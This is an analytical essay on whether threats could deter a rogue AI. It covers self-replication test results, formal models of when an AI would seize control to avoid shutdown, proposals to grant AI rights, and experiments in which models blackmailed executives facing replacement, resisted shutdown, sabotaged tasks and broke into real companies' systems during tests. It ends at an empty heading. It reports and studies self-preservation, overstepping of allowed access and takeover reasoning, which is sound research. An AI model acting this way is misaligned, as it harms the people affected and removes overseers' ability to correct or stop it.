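Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos consider a powerful AI outside human control. They argue that sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once such an AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy. They allow that such an AI may be unlikely in the near term. Some of their wording is cautious, but they also state flatly that the promise of retaliation could not coerce such an AI.

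Their argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system can copy itself, so destroying one copy does it little harm.
2. It has no territory for a defender to strike.
3. Sanctions and laws do not affect it.
4. Therefore threats of retaliation cannot deter it.

Their paper only implies the premise about territory. They also doubt that a rogue AI would weigh costs as a human adversary does. But a system that can carry out a long plan against human opposition has to compare the likely results of different actions, and one that could not do this would be much less dangerous.

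### Deleting one copy out of 1,000

Suppose a rogue system runs as 1,000 copies and a government deletes one of them. The loss depends on what the system values:

| What each copy values | Loss if one copy is deleted | Loss if all 1,000 are deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Its own continuation | everything for that copy, nothing for the other 999 | everything for every copy |
| The continuation of any copy | almost nothing | everything |
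| A result in the world | a thousandth of its capacity to work for that result | all of that capacity, but perhaps not the result |

If 1,000 copies of an AI system each cared only about its own survival, they would be separate attackers, and a government could threaten each one it found. Some might betray the others to save themselves.

If the system cared only that at least one copy of it continued, only a threat to destroy every copy would matter, and that would be hard to carry out. If there were 1,000 copies and a government had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of destroying them all. It would need a 99.93 percent chance of destroying each copy to have an even chance of destroying them all. The odds would be better if the copies shared a weakness or ran in the same few buildings, because one action could then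 disable many of them.

A system that valued only a result might not mind losing every copy if the result was already certain. Until then it would need enough copies to do the work. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of achieving its goal if it stays quiet, and an attack would raise that to 70 percent. Losing one copy in response would make almost no difference, so it attacks. But suppose it sees an even chance of a response that would destroy 900 copies and cut its chance of achieving the goal to 40 percent. Attacking would then leave it with a 55 percent chance overall, so it stays quiet. (Whether an AI would value its own survival is a separate question.)

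An organization that sends suicide attackers outlives them, just as an AI system can outlive a deleted copy, but the organization's leaders and backers usually have something to lose. Copies of an AI system may all have the same goals, which would leave no fearful leader to threaten. The system also doesn't need to recruit volunteers, since it can replace a deleted copy by making another. Shared goals would help the defender in one way, because a threat to something all the copies value should work on every copy that learns of it.

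### Evidence that AI systems can copy themselves

Success rates on the British government's tests of self-replication skills rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2025 the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. The tests were simplified and measured each skill separately, and the institute cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate or would try to.

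Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole process. They told models to break into a deliberately weak test server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Success rose quickly from one generation to the next:

| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
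| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only 15 percent of all its runs. The Claude and GPT models installed a downloadable model rather than copies of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

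Some open-weight models have copied themselves. The most successful did so in 33 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, the same model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with each new copy breaking into the next machine. No one intervened after the first copy received its instructions.

The experiment shows that models can do this when told to, but not that they would do it unprompted. Nobody was defending the servers, and the instructions named the target. Outside the experiment, an AI system would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful graphics processors, which are still a small share of the servers on the internet. Air and colleagues think this would probably be the main obstacle. But AI models have since broken into real organizations' systems during security tests, so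 they can reach some better-defended targets too.

Some general assessments have been more cautious. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that the systems of the time could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed conflicted. Their review came out in October but covered only systems available up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured. An AI system can therefore copy itself under favorable conditions, but it remains uncertain how well copies would spread and survive when people were trying to stop them.

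### Territory, sanctions and law

A rogue AI would not govern a country, but every copy would have to run on a physical machine that uses electricity. However, those machines would probably belong to other people. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that large AI models already run across several data centers. A system that had spread through hacked servers could be in many countries at once, so striking it would resemble bombing an armed group that hides among civilians.

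Generous and colleagues list an AI's control of its own computing power or energy as one reason force might fail. Such control would make the system harder to switch off, but it would also create a target for retaliation. A power station or data center that served only the rogue AI would be easier to find than copies scattered across other people's servers, and striking it would harm fewer bystanders.

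Sanctions and laws can affect the people and companies an AI system depends on, even if they cannot deter a program that has no legal standing and no body to imprison. A hosting company that fears a large fine has a reason to check who is renting its machines, and a bank can freeze an account regardless of who is using it. The premise that an actor is indifferent to retaliation is true of an AI system considered on its own, but much weaker for one that still needs human society to operate.

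### What may still be within reach

A rogue AI might have at least five things that a government could threaten:

| Target | What a government could threaten | Why the threat might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | to disconnect or destroy the machines it uses | the system may move to others, and people may need the machines |
| Money | to freeze its accounts | it may earn or steal more under false names |
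| Human helpers | to prosecute them | they may not know that they are working for an AI |
| Secrecy | to expose it | it may hide well, or no longer need to hide |
| Its goal | to make the result harder to achieve | people may not know the goal or be able to affect it |

Secrecy matters most while the system is weak. An attack would lead people to search for the system, so it would have a reason to wait until it could survive a search. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggests that the early stages of an AI's attempt to gain power may leave obvious traces, but that a more capable agent might learn to leave fewer and to pace its activity. The threat of exposure might therefore only delay an attack until the system was strong enough to survive discovery. The delay would be valuable if people used it to look for the system.

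After an attack, investigators would first have to establish that a rogue AI was responsible. Attribution emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, in which participants advised an imaginary president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

A threat to an AI system's goal would matter to the system even if it did not care about any of its copies. The United States knew that the rebels in the southern Philippines wanted autonomy when it threatened that goal, but a government might have to guess an AI's goal from its behavior. If it guessed wrong, the system would not care about the threat. If the goal was to benefit certain people, threatening the goal could also mean threatening those people.

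### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that very little research addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing and neutralizing such a system. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), is one of the few detailed assessments. It considers an AI that has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer does not discuss deterrence, but his findings help show whether an AI would have reason to believe a threat.

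The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 explosions. These explosions could cripple power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear states might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and the AI might recover from backups, in which case the attack would have hurt humanity more than the AI.

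Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and industry, probably without cutting every connection. At best it would contain the AI, leaving people to coordinate the rest of their response without the internet. Vermeer thinks specialized AI programs that hunt the rogue system, or compete with it for computing power, are relatively more promising and would do less damage. But these programs are speculative and might themselves escape control.

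A threat to use such measures is hard to believe because they would also harm the defender. Suppose a response would do 600 units of harm to the defender and have a 30 percent chance of stopping the AI. Using it would make sense only if the AI would otherwise do more than 2,000 units of harm (0.3 × 2,000 = 600). The threat might be credible against an attempt to destroy civilization, but not against theft, sabotage or the quiet takeover of more servers. An AI could gain a great deal of power through steps that were each too small to justify the response.

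Threats of smaller measures are easier to believe. Vermeer suggests that cutting the power to a group of data centers would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where people can identify particular targets. One government might reach only a few copies this way, but several governments with a plan agreed beforehand could reach many more. Generous and colleagues also recommend preparing teams and resources in advance, and warn that training AI on the methods used to detect malicious behavior is like giving an enemy one's war plans. To deter a rogue AI, governments would have to make the threatened response known while hiding how they would find the copies.

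To be deterred, a rogue AI would also need a reason to think that restraint would save it. Governments would probably try to destroy an uncontrolled AI whether or not it had attacked anyone. In the earlier example, the system stayed quiet because that gave it a 60 percent chance of achieving its goal. Suppose instead that governments had a 50 percent chance of destroying 900 copies whether or not it attacked, and that losing them without having attacked would leave it only a 30 percent chance of achieving its goal. Staying quiet would then give it a 45 percent chance overall (half of 60 plus half of 30), compared with 55 percent for attacking, so it would attack. To deter it, governments would have to offer it a future it could tolerate and convince it that they would keep their word. They might reasonably refuse, because a system they left running could use the time to become harder to stop.

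## Whether an AI's interest in survival makes it deterrable

A threat to shut down an AI system can influence it only if the system would lose something by shutdown. Most people fear death for its own sake, but an AI might not. The usual reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown anyway is instrumental self-preservation, since it cannot pursue its goal unless it is running. This suggests an argument that people could deter it:

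1. A capable AI can achieve most goals better if it keeps running.
2. It will therefore try to avoid shutdown.
3. Therefore a threat to shut it down for misbehaving gives it a reason to behave.

Critics doubt that the second step follows from the first. The third step has a different weakness, because threatening to shut the AI down may also give it a reason to attack first.

### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

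In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro listed self-protection among the drives that any sufficiently advanced AI system would have. Bostrom argued more generally in 2012 that some aims, such as self-preservation, help with so many final goals that AI systems with very different goals are likely to share them.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) gives a standard example. A factory owner tells a powerful AI to make as many paper clips as possible, then tries to unplug it. The AI may not care about survival itself, but it can't make more paper clips once unplugged, so it has a reason to stop the owner and anyone else who might unplug it.

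An AI's reason to avoid being replaced depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants the world to contain as many paper clips as possible, it loses nothing when its owner replaces it with a better paper-clip maker. It does lose if it values only the clips it makes itself, because the replacement's clips don't count.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usefulness of survival is not enough to show that an AI will resist shutdown. An AI may have several goals, and survival may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. Whether it resists then depends on how it weighs those goals. The usefulness of survival also reveals little about how an AI would act in the most important cases. Many goals would suffer in a global catastrophe, so an AI might resist an interruption to its ordinary work but accept shutdown when people warn it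 that it is about to cause such a catastrophe.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI agents are likely to resist shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in a broad class of decision problems, most possible reward functions (numerical descriptions of what an agent is trying to get) favor avoiding shutdown. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this work to trained agents by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favors shutdown in a new situation, they could construct others that favor staying on. Thorstad objects that real systems generalize from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if its training never included one.

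The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation, because it is a sign that carrying on may be dangerous and because an agent that cares about people's wishes will not want to ignore it. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather keep what he finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

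These objections show that resistance to shutdown is not inevitable, but they do not show that it is unlikely, and some current models have resisted shutdown in experiments. They are also not very reassuring about deterrence. An AI that accepts shutdown out of concern for people probably does not need deterring. The dangerous case is an AI that has a harmful goal and would lose nothing by being shut down.

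### How the threat can lead to a first strike

An AI that expects people to shut it down no matter how it behaves is in the same position as the cornered attacker. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when such an AI would try to seize control.

The model divides time into steps. The AI earns 1 unit of reward in each step until people shut it down, after which it earns nothing. It can instead "confront" people, which means permanently removing their ability to shut it down. Its choice depends on three quantities:

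- p, the shutdown probability, is the chance in each step that people shut down an AI that has been cooperating.
- γ, the discount factor, is the value of a reward one step from now compared with the same reward today. A γ of 0.99 means that the AI values it 99 percent as much.
- C, the cost of confrontation, is what the AI loses, once, by seizing control.

A cooperating AI has a chance of 1 − p of surviving each step. The total value of cooperating is therefore 1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If the AI confronts people, it pays C and earns nothing in the first step, but then earns 1 in every later step without any risk of shutdown. That is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … − C, or γ/(1 − γ) − C. Confrontation is the better choice when

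**C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))**

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The AI therefore confronts people if doing so costs it 1 unit, but not if it costs 50. Less patient systems will accept only smaller costs:

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Cost of confrontation | Value of cooperating | Value of confronting | Choice |
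|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 | 50.25 | 98 | confronts |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50 | 50.25 | 49 | cooperates |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3 | 5.26 | 6 | confronts |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5 | 5.26 | 4 | cooperates |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 1.33 | 1 | cooperates |

A higher risk of shutdown makes the AI more willing to fight. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would accept a loss of up to 8 to escape a 0.1 percent risk per step, and up to about 90 to escape a 10 percent risk. If people never shut down a cooperating AI, it would gain nothing by confronting them.

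People may also shut the AI down first if they know that it would gain from confrontation, which leaves it with even less reason to cooperate. Saklakov concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would lose by confronting people. People would also have to know this, and Saklakov warns that checking a complex system's incentives may be impractical. They could therefore shut down an AI that has no wish to fight because they suspect that it does.

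### The assumptions behind Saklakov's result

The most important assumption is that confrontation always succeeds. An AI that is certain to win has no punishment to fear, so the model leaves out deterrence by punishment altogether. Suppose instead that confrontation can fail, and that failure leads to certain shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of 1, the AI needs the following chance of success before it will try:

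| Chance of shutdown per step if it cooperates | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 93% |
| 1% | 50 | 52% |
| 10% | 9 | 10% |

The punishment for a failed attack is the same in each row, but it deters a fairly secure AI much more than one that expects to be shut down soon. With a 60 percent chance of success, the AI in the first row would cooperate and the AIs in the other two would attack. People can therefore weaken their threat by shutting down well-behaved systems too readily.

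Saklakov also keeps the shutdown probability p fixed, whatever the AI does. If people trusted the AI more the longer it cooperated, p would fall over time and cooperation would be worth more. Finally, Saklakov assumes that the AI earns as much after seizing control as it did before. An AI that depended on people to repair its machines or supply its electricity might earn much less.

The result does not apply to an AI that strongly objects to harming or disobeying people. Saklakov represents such an AI by making C so large that confrontation is never worthwhile. For a misaligned AI, C covers only practical losses, such as resources spent on the takeover.

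### The dilemma for designers

Developers could remove the motive for a first strike by building systems that do not mind shutdown, but the threat of shutdown would then not deter those systems. If one of them had a harmful goal, it would be like the indifferent attacker in the worked example.

An AI that wanted to be shut down might misbehave to bring that about, as some attackers shoot at the police in the hope of being killed. Thornley therefore wants systems that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, don't prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

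According to Thorstad, Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If it will run for five hours, it prefers to achieve more in that time rather than less. But it does not prefer running for five hours to running for two, so it has no reason to resist being shut down three hours early.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents of this kind in simple games where they collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game longer. The training rewarded agents for choosing at random between a short and a long game, and for collecting as many coins as they could in whichever they chose. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

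Thorstad objects that this kind of indifference makes systems less useful. In one example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Ordinary agents tend to press it because they then have time to collect both coins. An indifferent agent chooses the short game half the time, and would still do so if the long game offered a thousand coins. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and doubts that the evidence of danger is strong enough to justify them. The objection is fair for tasks in which running longer does a lot of good. But Cullen and colleagues knew about this drawback, and a developer might accept it for a system that could do great harm.

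An agent that is indifferent to shutdown may still respond to other threats. The coin-collecting agent prefers more coins to fewer in a game of any given length, so a threat to take some of its coins could influence it. In the decision rule, its L is zero for shutdown but positive for such a fine.

Indifference to shutdown is probably the safer choice for a system that developers still control. People can incapacitate a system that does not resist by switching it off, which requires no threat. The loss of deterrence matters more if the system could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed, because switching it off afterwards would be too late and the prospect of shutdown would not have discouraged it.

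Another approach is to make a system unsure what people want. In the "off-switch game", a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such a system may allow people to switch it off because it takes their attempt as evidence that it is doing something wrong. This avoids the dilemma, since the system accepts shutdown without being indifferent to the harm it might do. But it works only if the system cares what people want, which a badly misaligned AI may not.

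### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing what a misaligned AI can expect if it behaves well. They consider systems with roughly human abilities, which could do great harm but would risk losing a war with humanity. Under current law, an AI is property that its owner may delete or retrain. The owner of a misaligned AI would usually want to do so, because a system that better shared the owner's goals would be more valuable. The AI would therefore have a reason to resist, and governments would side with the owner.

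Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack means shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI. An AI attack means permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

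This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off in peace. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. Humans face the same choice. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can.

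Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would solve the problem. In one version of their model, people keep the AI running but make it work mostly for them. People get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500, so it obeys, because rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But people could do better by withdrawing the right later, and an AI that expected this would attack now. The arrangement is also fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI the 1,000 it needed and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it.

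Salib and Goldstein instead recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over damage. An AI could then trade a new vaccine for computing power to use as it liked. Courts could not enforce a promise never to destroy humanity, because there might be no courts left after someone broke it, but they could enforce small trades. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

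This calculation values a trade in the distant future the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future trades would generally increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if the AI is extremely patient. With a discount factor of 0.99, even an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of only 300. For the series to be worth 5,000, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.9994, or each trade would have to be worth 50. Their argument therefore depends on trade being very valuable compared with what the AI could seize.

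Greater patience makes peace more attractive to the AI in Salib and Goldstein's model, but makes confrontation more attractive in Saklakov's. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attack brings a single large gain and ends all future trade. In Saklakov's model, the AI loses nothing it needs by overpowering people and goes on earning rewards without them.

If the AI valued trade, people could threaten it with more than shutdown. A court could fine an AI that owned property or bar it from some kinds of business, with smaller penalties for smaller offenses. In the decision rule, the prospect of trade raises V, the value of not attacking, and owning property raises L, what the AI could lose.

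The two sides would still need to trust each other, because attacking remains the best response for a side that expects to be attacked. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI and the other payoffs stay the same. The AI then trades only if it thinks people are less than 50 percent likely to attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights early, while they are still too weak to demand them, to show that people intend to cooperate.

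### When trade would not keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI strong enough to take everything while losing little would have no reason to trade. They also show how the terms of peace depend on strength. If a war would destroy 20 percent of the world's resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each would expect to get 40 percent. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. But if the AI had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would expect 72 percent and would refuse any smaller share. If war destroyed nothing and the AI was certain to win, no peaceful division would leave it better off than war.

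Rights could also help an AI become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or research to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein would forbid these uses and require AI systems to disclose information about their activities. They argue that rights would at worst delay a war that was coming anyway, but this assumes that peace is impossible without rights, and they acknowledge that other models of the conflict are possible. If an AI would otherwise have stayed under control, giving it property might create a new danger.

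Salib and Goldstein also suggest a "dead-hand system" that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. The AI would then have less to gain from winning, and they think people could manage without those chips more easily than an AI could. This is a more believable threat than a nuclear pulse, but carrying it out would do people more harm as they came to depend more on AI.

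Trade cannot serve some goals, even if the AI is not especially strong. An AI that wanted humanity to disappear would have no reason to keep its trading partners alive, although it might trade while preparing to attack. It would be like a terrorist group whose goals are exactly opposed to a government's.

Harmless-sounding goals can create the same conflict. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that is better than people at every job and whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If computer chips are its scarcest resource, it may still pay people to maintain its machines, because using chips to control repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes. But if energy is its scarcest resource, people compete with it for the energy they need to live, and it would do better to take the power supply and let them starve.

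Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade can reduce human conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for parties that favored peace. The experiment is good evidence that a financial stake can change people's political choices, but weaker evidence about AI systems, because the people in these studies had families, neighbors and many other reasons to want peace. An AI with a single goal might value peace only for what it could gain through trade, and stop valuing peace once it had what it needed.

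## How AI models respond to threats in experiments

In experiments, current AI models tend to behave better when told that auditors may check their conduct. But models playing the leaders of nuclear powers usually answered threats by escalating. Whether either result would carry over to a real threat depends partly on whether the models thought the situation was real.

### Blackmail by models facing replacement

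In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues had 16 models handle a fictional company's email. Salib (2025) describes the setup in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. The model reads that an executive named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In some versions, other emails show that colleagues have already failed to change his mind. Five leading models from five companies threatened to expose the affair in 79 to 96 percent of runs. In control runs without the plan to replace the model, none blackmailed anyone.

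Kyle meant to replace the model however it behaved, so his plan was not a deterrent threat. That put the model in the position of the cornered attacker. Fear of replacement also cannot explain all the misconduct. In another scenario, nobody threatened the models, but the company had adopted plans that conflicted with their assigned goal. They leaked confidential documents in 4 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model.

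These rates no longer apply to Anthropic's newest models. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the company's version of the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the earlier blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to how AIs behave in its training text. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

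Training an experimental model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Training a model to advise users about their own ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct on such tests to about zero. Neither method used a threat, and in the decision rule both are closer to lowering G, the value of success, than to raising L, the loss from retaliation.

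A perfect score on one test is limited evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the test, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Some models from other developers still blackmailed frequently in 2026. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also reports new failures in simulations, including one in which a model helped a company founder mislead his investors.

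### Telling models that someone may check

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tests deterrence more directly. It uses the blackmail scenario with Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Each model's instructions stated a 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95 percent probability of an audit. As the stated probability rose, harmful behavior declined by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The models' written reasoning also included more discussion of the probability.

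In the decision rule, a more likely audit raises *a*, the chance of being identified. That should matter only if the model would lose something by being caught, and a model that already expects to be replaced may have little left to lose. The audit could also have worked as denial, since someone who discovered the blackmail in time could stop it. Or the model may have treated the warning as a reminder of how the company wanted it to behave. The decline therefore shows that the statement changed the models' behavior, but not that they feared punishment.

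Threats to others did not consistently restrain the models. The researchers told them that misconduct would lead to layoffs in the engineering team or to the deactivation of other AI instances. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, and the paper concludes that self-preservation outweighed them. The models may instead have given little weight to the engineers or the other instances. The result counts against the idea that a warning improves behavior regardless of what it threatens.

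In another condition, the instructions explicitly identified the scenario as a behavioral evaluation. This made little difference to Opus 4 and partly reduced harmful behavior by R1. It reduced harmful behavior by Sonnet 4 about as much as a high probability of an audit did.

### Imitation, suspicion of a test, or weighing consequences

The audit results have at least three possible explanations. A model may imitate human writing about deterrence, in which people often behave better when someone may be watching. It may suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Or it may weigh the consequences of its actions, as the decision rule assumes.

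Suspicion of being tested could explain the whole effect in Sonnet 4, because the evaluation label worked as well as a likely audit. It explains Opus 4's behavior poorly, since that model responded to the audit but hardly at all to the label. Suspicion also doesn't always improve behavior. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a simulated research job that included an experiment it had objected to. The model secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs where it said the situation might be a test, and in four of the other eight.

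The models' written reasoning about the probability gives some support to the idea that they weighed consequences. But a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behavior, and a model imitating a cautious employee would write much the same thing. Three further experiments would help to separate the explanations:

| Experiment | If the model imitates text | If it suspects a test | If it weighs consequences |
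|---|---|---|---|
| The auditors can look but cannot act on what they find | harm falls | harm falls | little change |
| A meaningless symbol replaces the warning, after the model has learned that a penalty often follows it | little change | little change | harm falls |
| The usual warning appears, but the model has no suspicion of a test | harm falls | little change | harm falls |

The predictions are simplified, because more than one explanation may be true of the same model. The third experiment also needs a good way to detect suspicion that the model does not mention. The second experiment would be the most useful for deterrence. A model that imitates a careful person closely enough may be just as deterrable as one that really weighs consequences, but only if it keeps up the imitation when the threat is unlike anything in its training.

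### Resistance to shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested whether models resist shutdown, in an experiment that Thorstad describes. The models were answering a series of questions, and partway through they learned that asking for the next one would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

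Schlatter and colleagues concluded that some leading systems may show resistance in some situations, and that it may be hard to eliminate. Thorstad accepts that the evidence suggests this, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could equally be evidence against widespread resistance.

The test is weak evidence about whether a threat of shutdown would deter a model, because shutdown did not depend on misbehavior and good behavior could not prevent it. A model that resisted may have done so only to finish the questions. Resistance after the last question would be better evidence that the model preferred to keep running.

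Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI models will act to avoid shutdown. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro resorted to sabotage in a simulation where it worked as a personal agent and faced shutdown. But Anthropic describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried eight times to abandon a hacking exercise after making it impossible to complete, while a fault in the setup kept the exercise running. Giving up a task is different from accepting permanent shutdown, but a model determined to keep running no matter what would have had no reason to try to quit.

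### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then simultaneously chose an action. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and did not have to do what they had announced.

Threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and after 18 percent of those at or above the level of using tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of all choices.

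The models did respond to credibility. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its promise. Its opponents concluded that they could escalate safely, and it lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent of those games. The deadline acted like a lower V in the decision rule, because waiting meant certain defeat. A model's restraint in one situation may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave when it faces defeat.

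The 25 percent figure is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks. Judging whether nuclear threats helped would require comparing it with how often opponents de-escalated after milder moves. The figure also comes from crises already under way, in which many threats are meant to compel rather than deter, and it leaves out any attack that a player considered and rejected for fear of the response. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because random accidents built into the game made its actions more extreme than it had chosen.

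The instructions may also have encouraged escalation, because they described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. Most importantly, the models were playing a part, and a model whose simulated country was destroyed lost nothing except perhaps the game. Payne's results are therefore better evidence of the advice such models might give a government than of how a model would respond to a threat against itself.

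### Break-ins at real companies during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, the one involving the early version of Opus 4.6.

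In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access to the real internet. Anthropic at first thought the models had made an arguably reasonable mistake in treating real systems as part of the exercise. In September it revised this view after finding that some models had discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real.

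The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Researchers later showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion after only about 1 percent of its actions. It treated signs that the systems were real as signs of an elaborate simulation. For example, when security companies' scanners installed the software, it treated them as part of the exercise.

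Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with the evidence changed. At one point in the incident, with stronger evidence that the target was real, the model said its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it continued the attack just as often, in about 45 percent of replays. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated unambiguously that the server was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

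Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems fell from 69 to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Neither message threatened the model, so these reductions were not the result of deterrence.

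Letting a model quit without penalty also helped. An unreleased research model had started attacking outside systems after losing access to its assigned target. Researchers replayed the episode and told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every one of these replays, it quit within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. In the decision rule, the offer raised V, the value of not attacking.

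### Why a threat fails when the situation seems unreal

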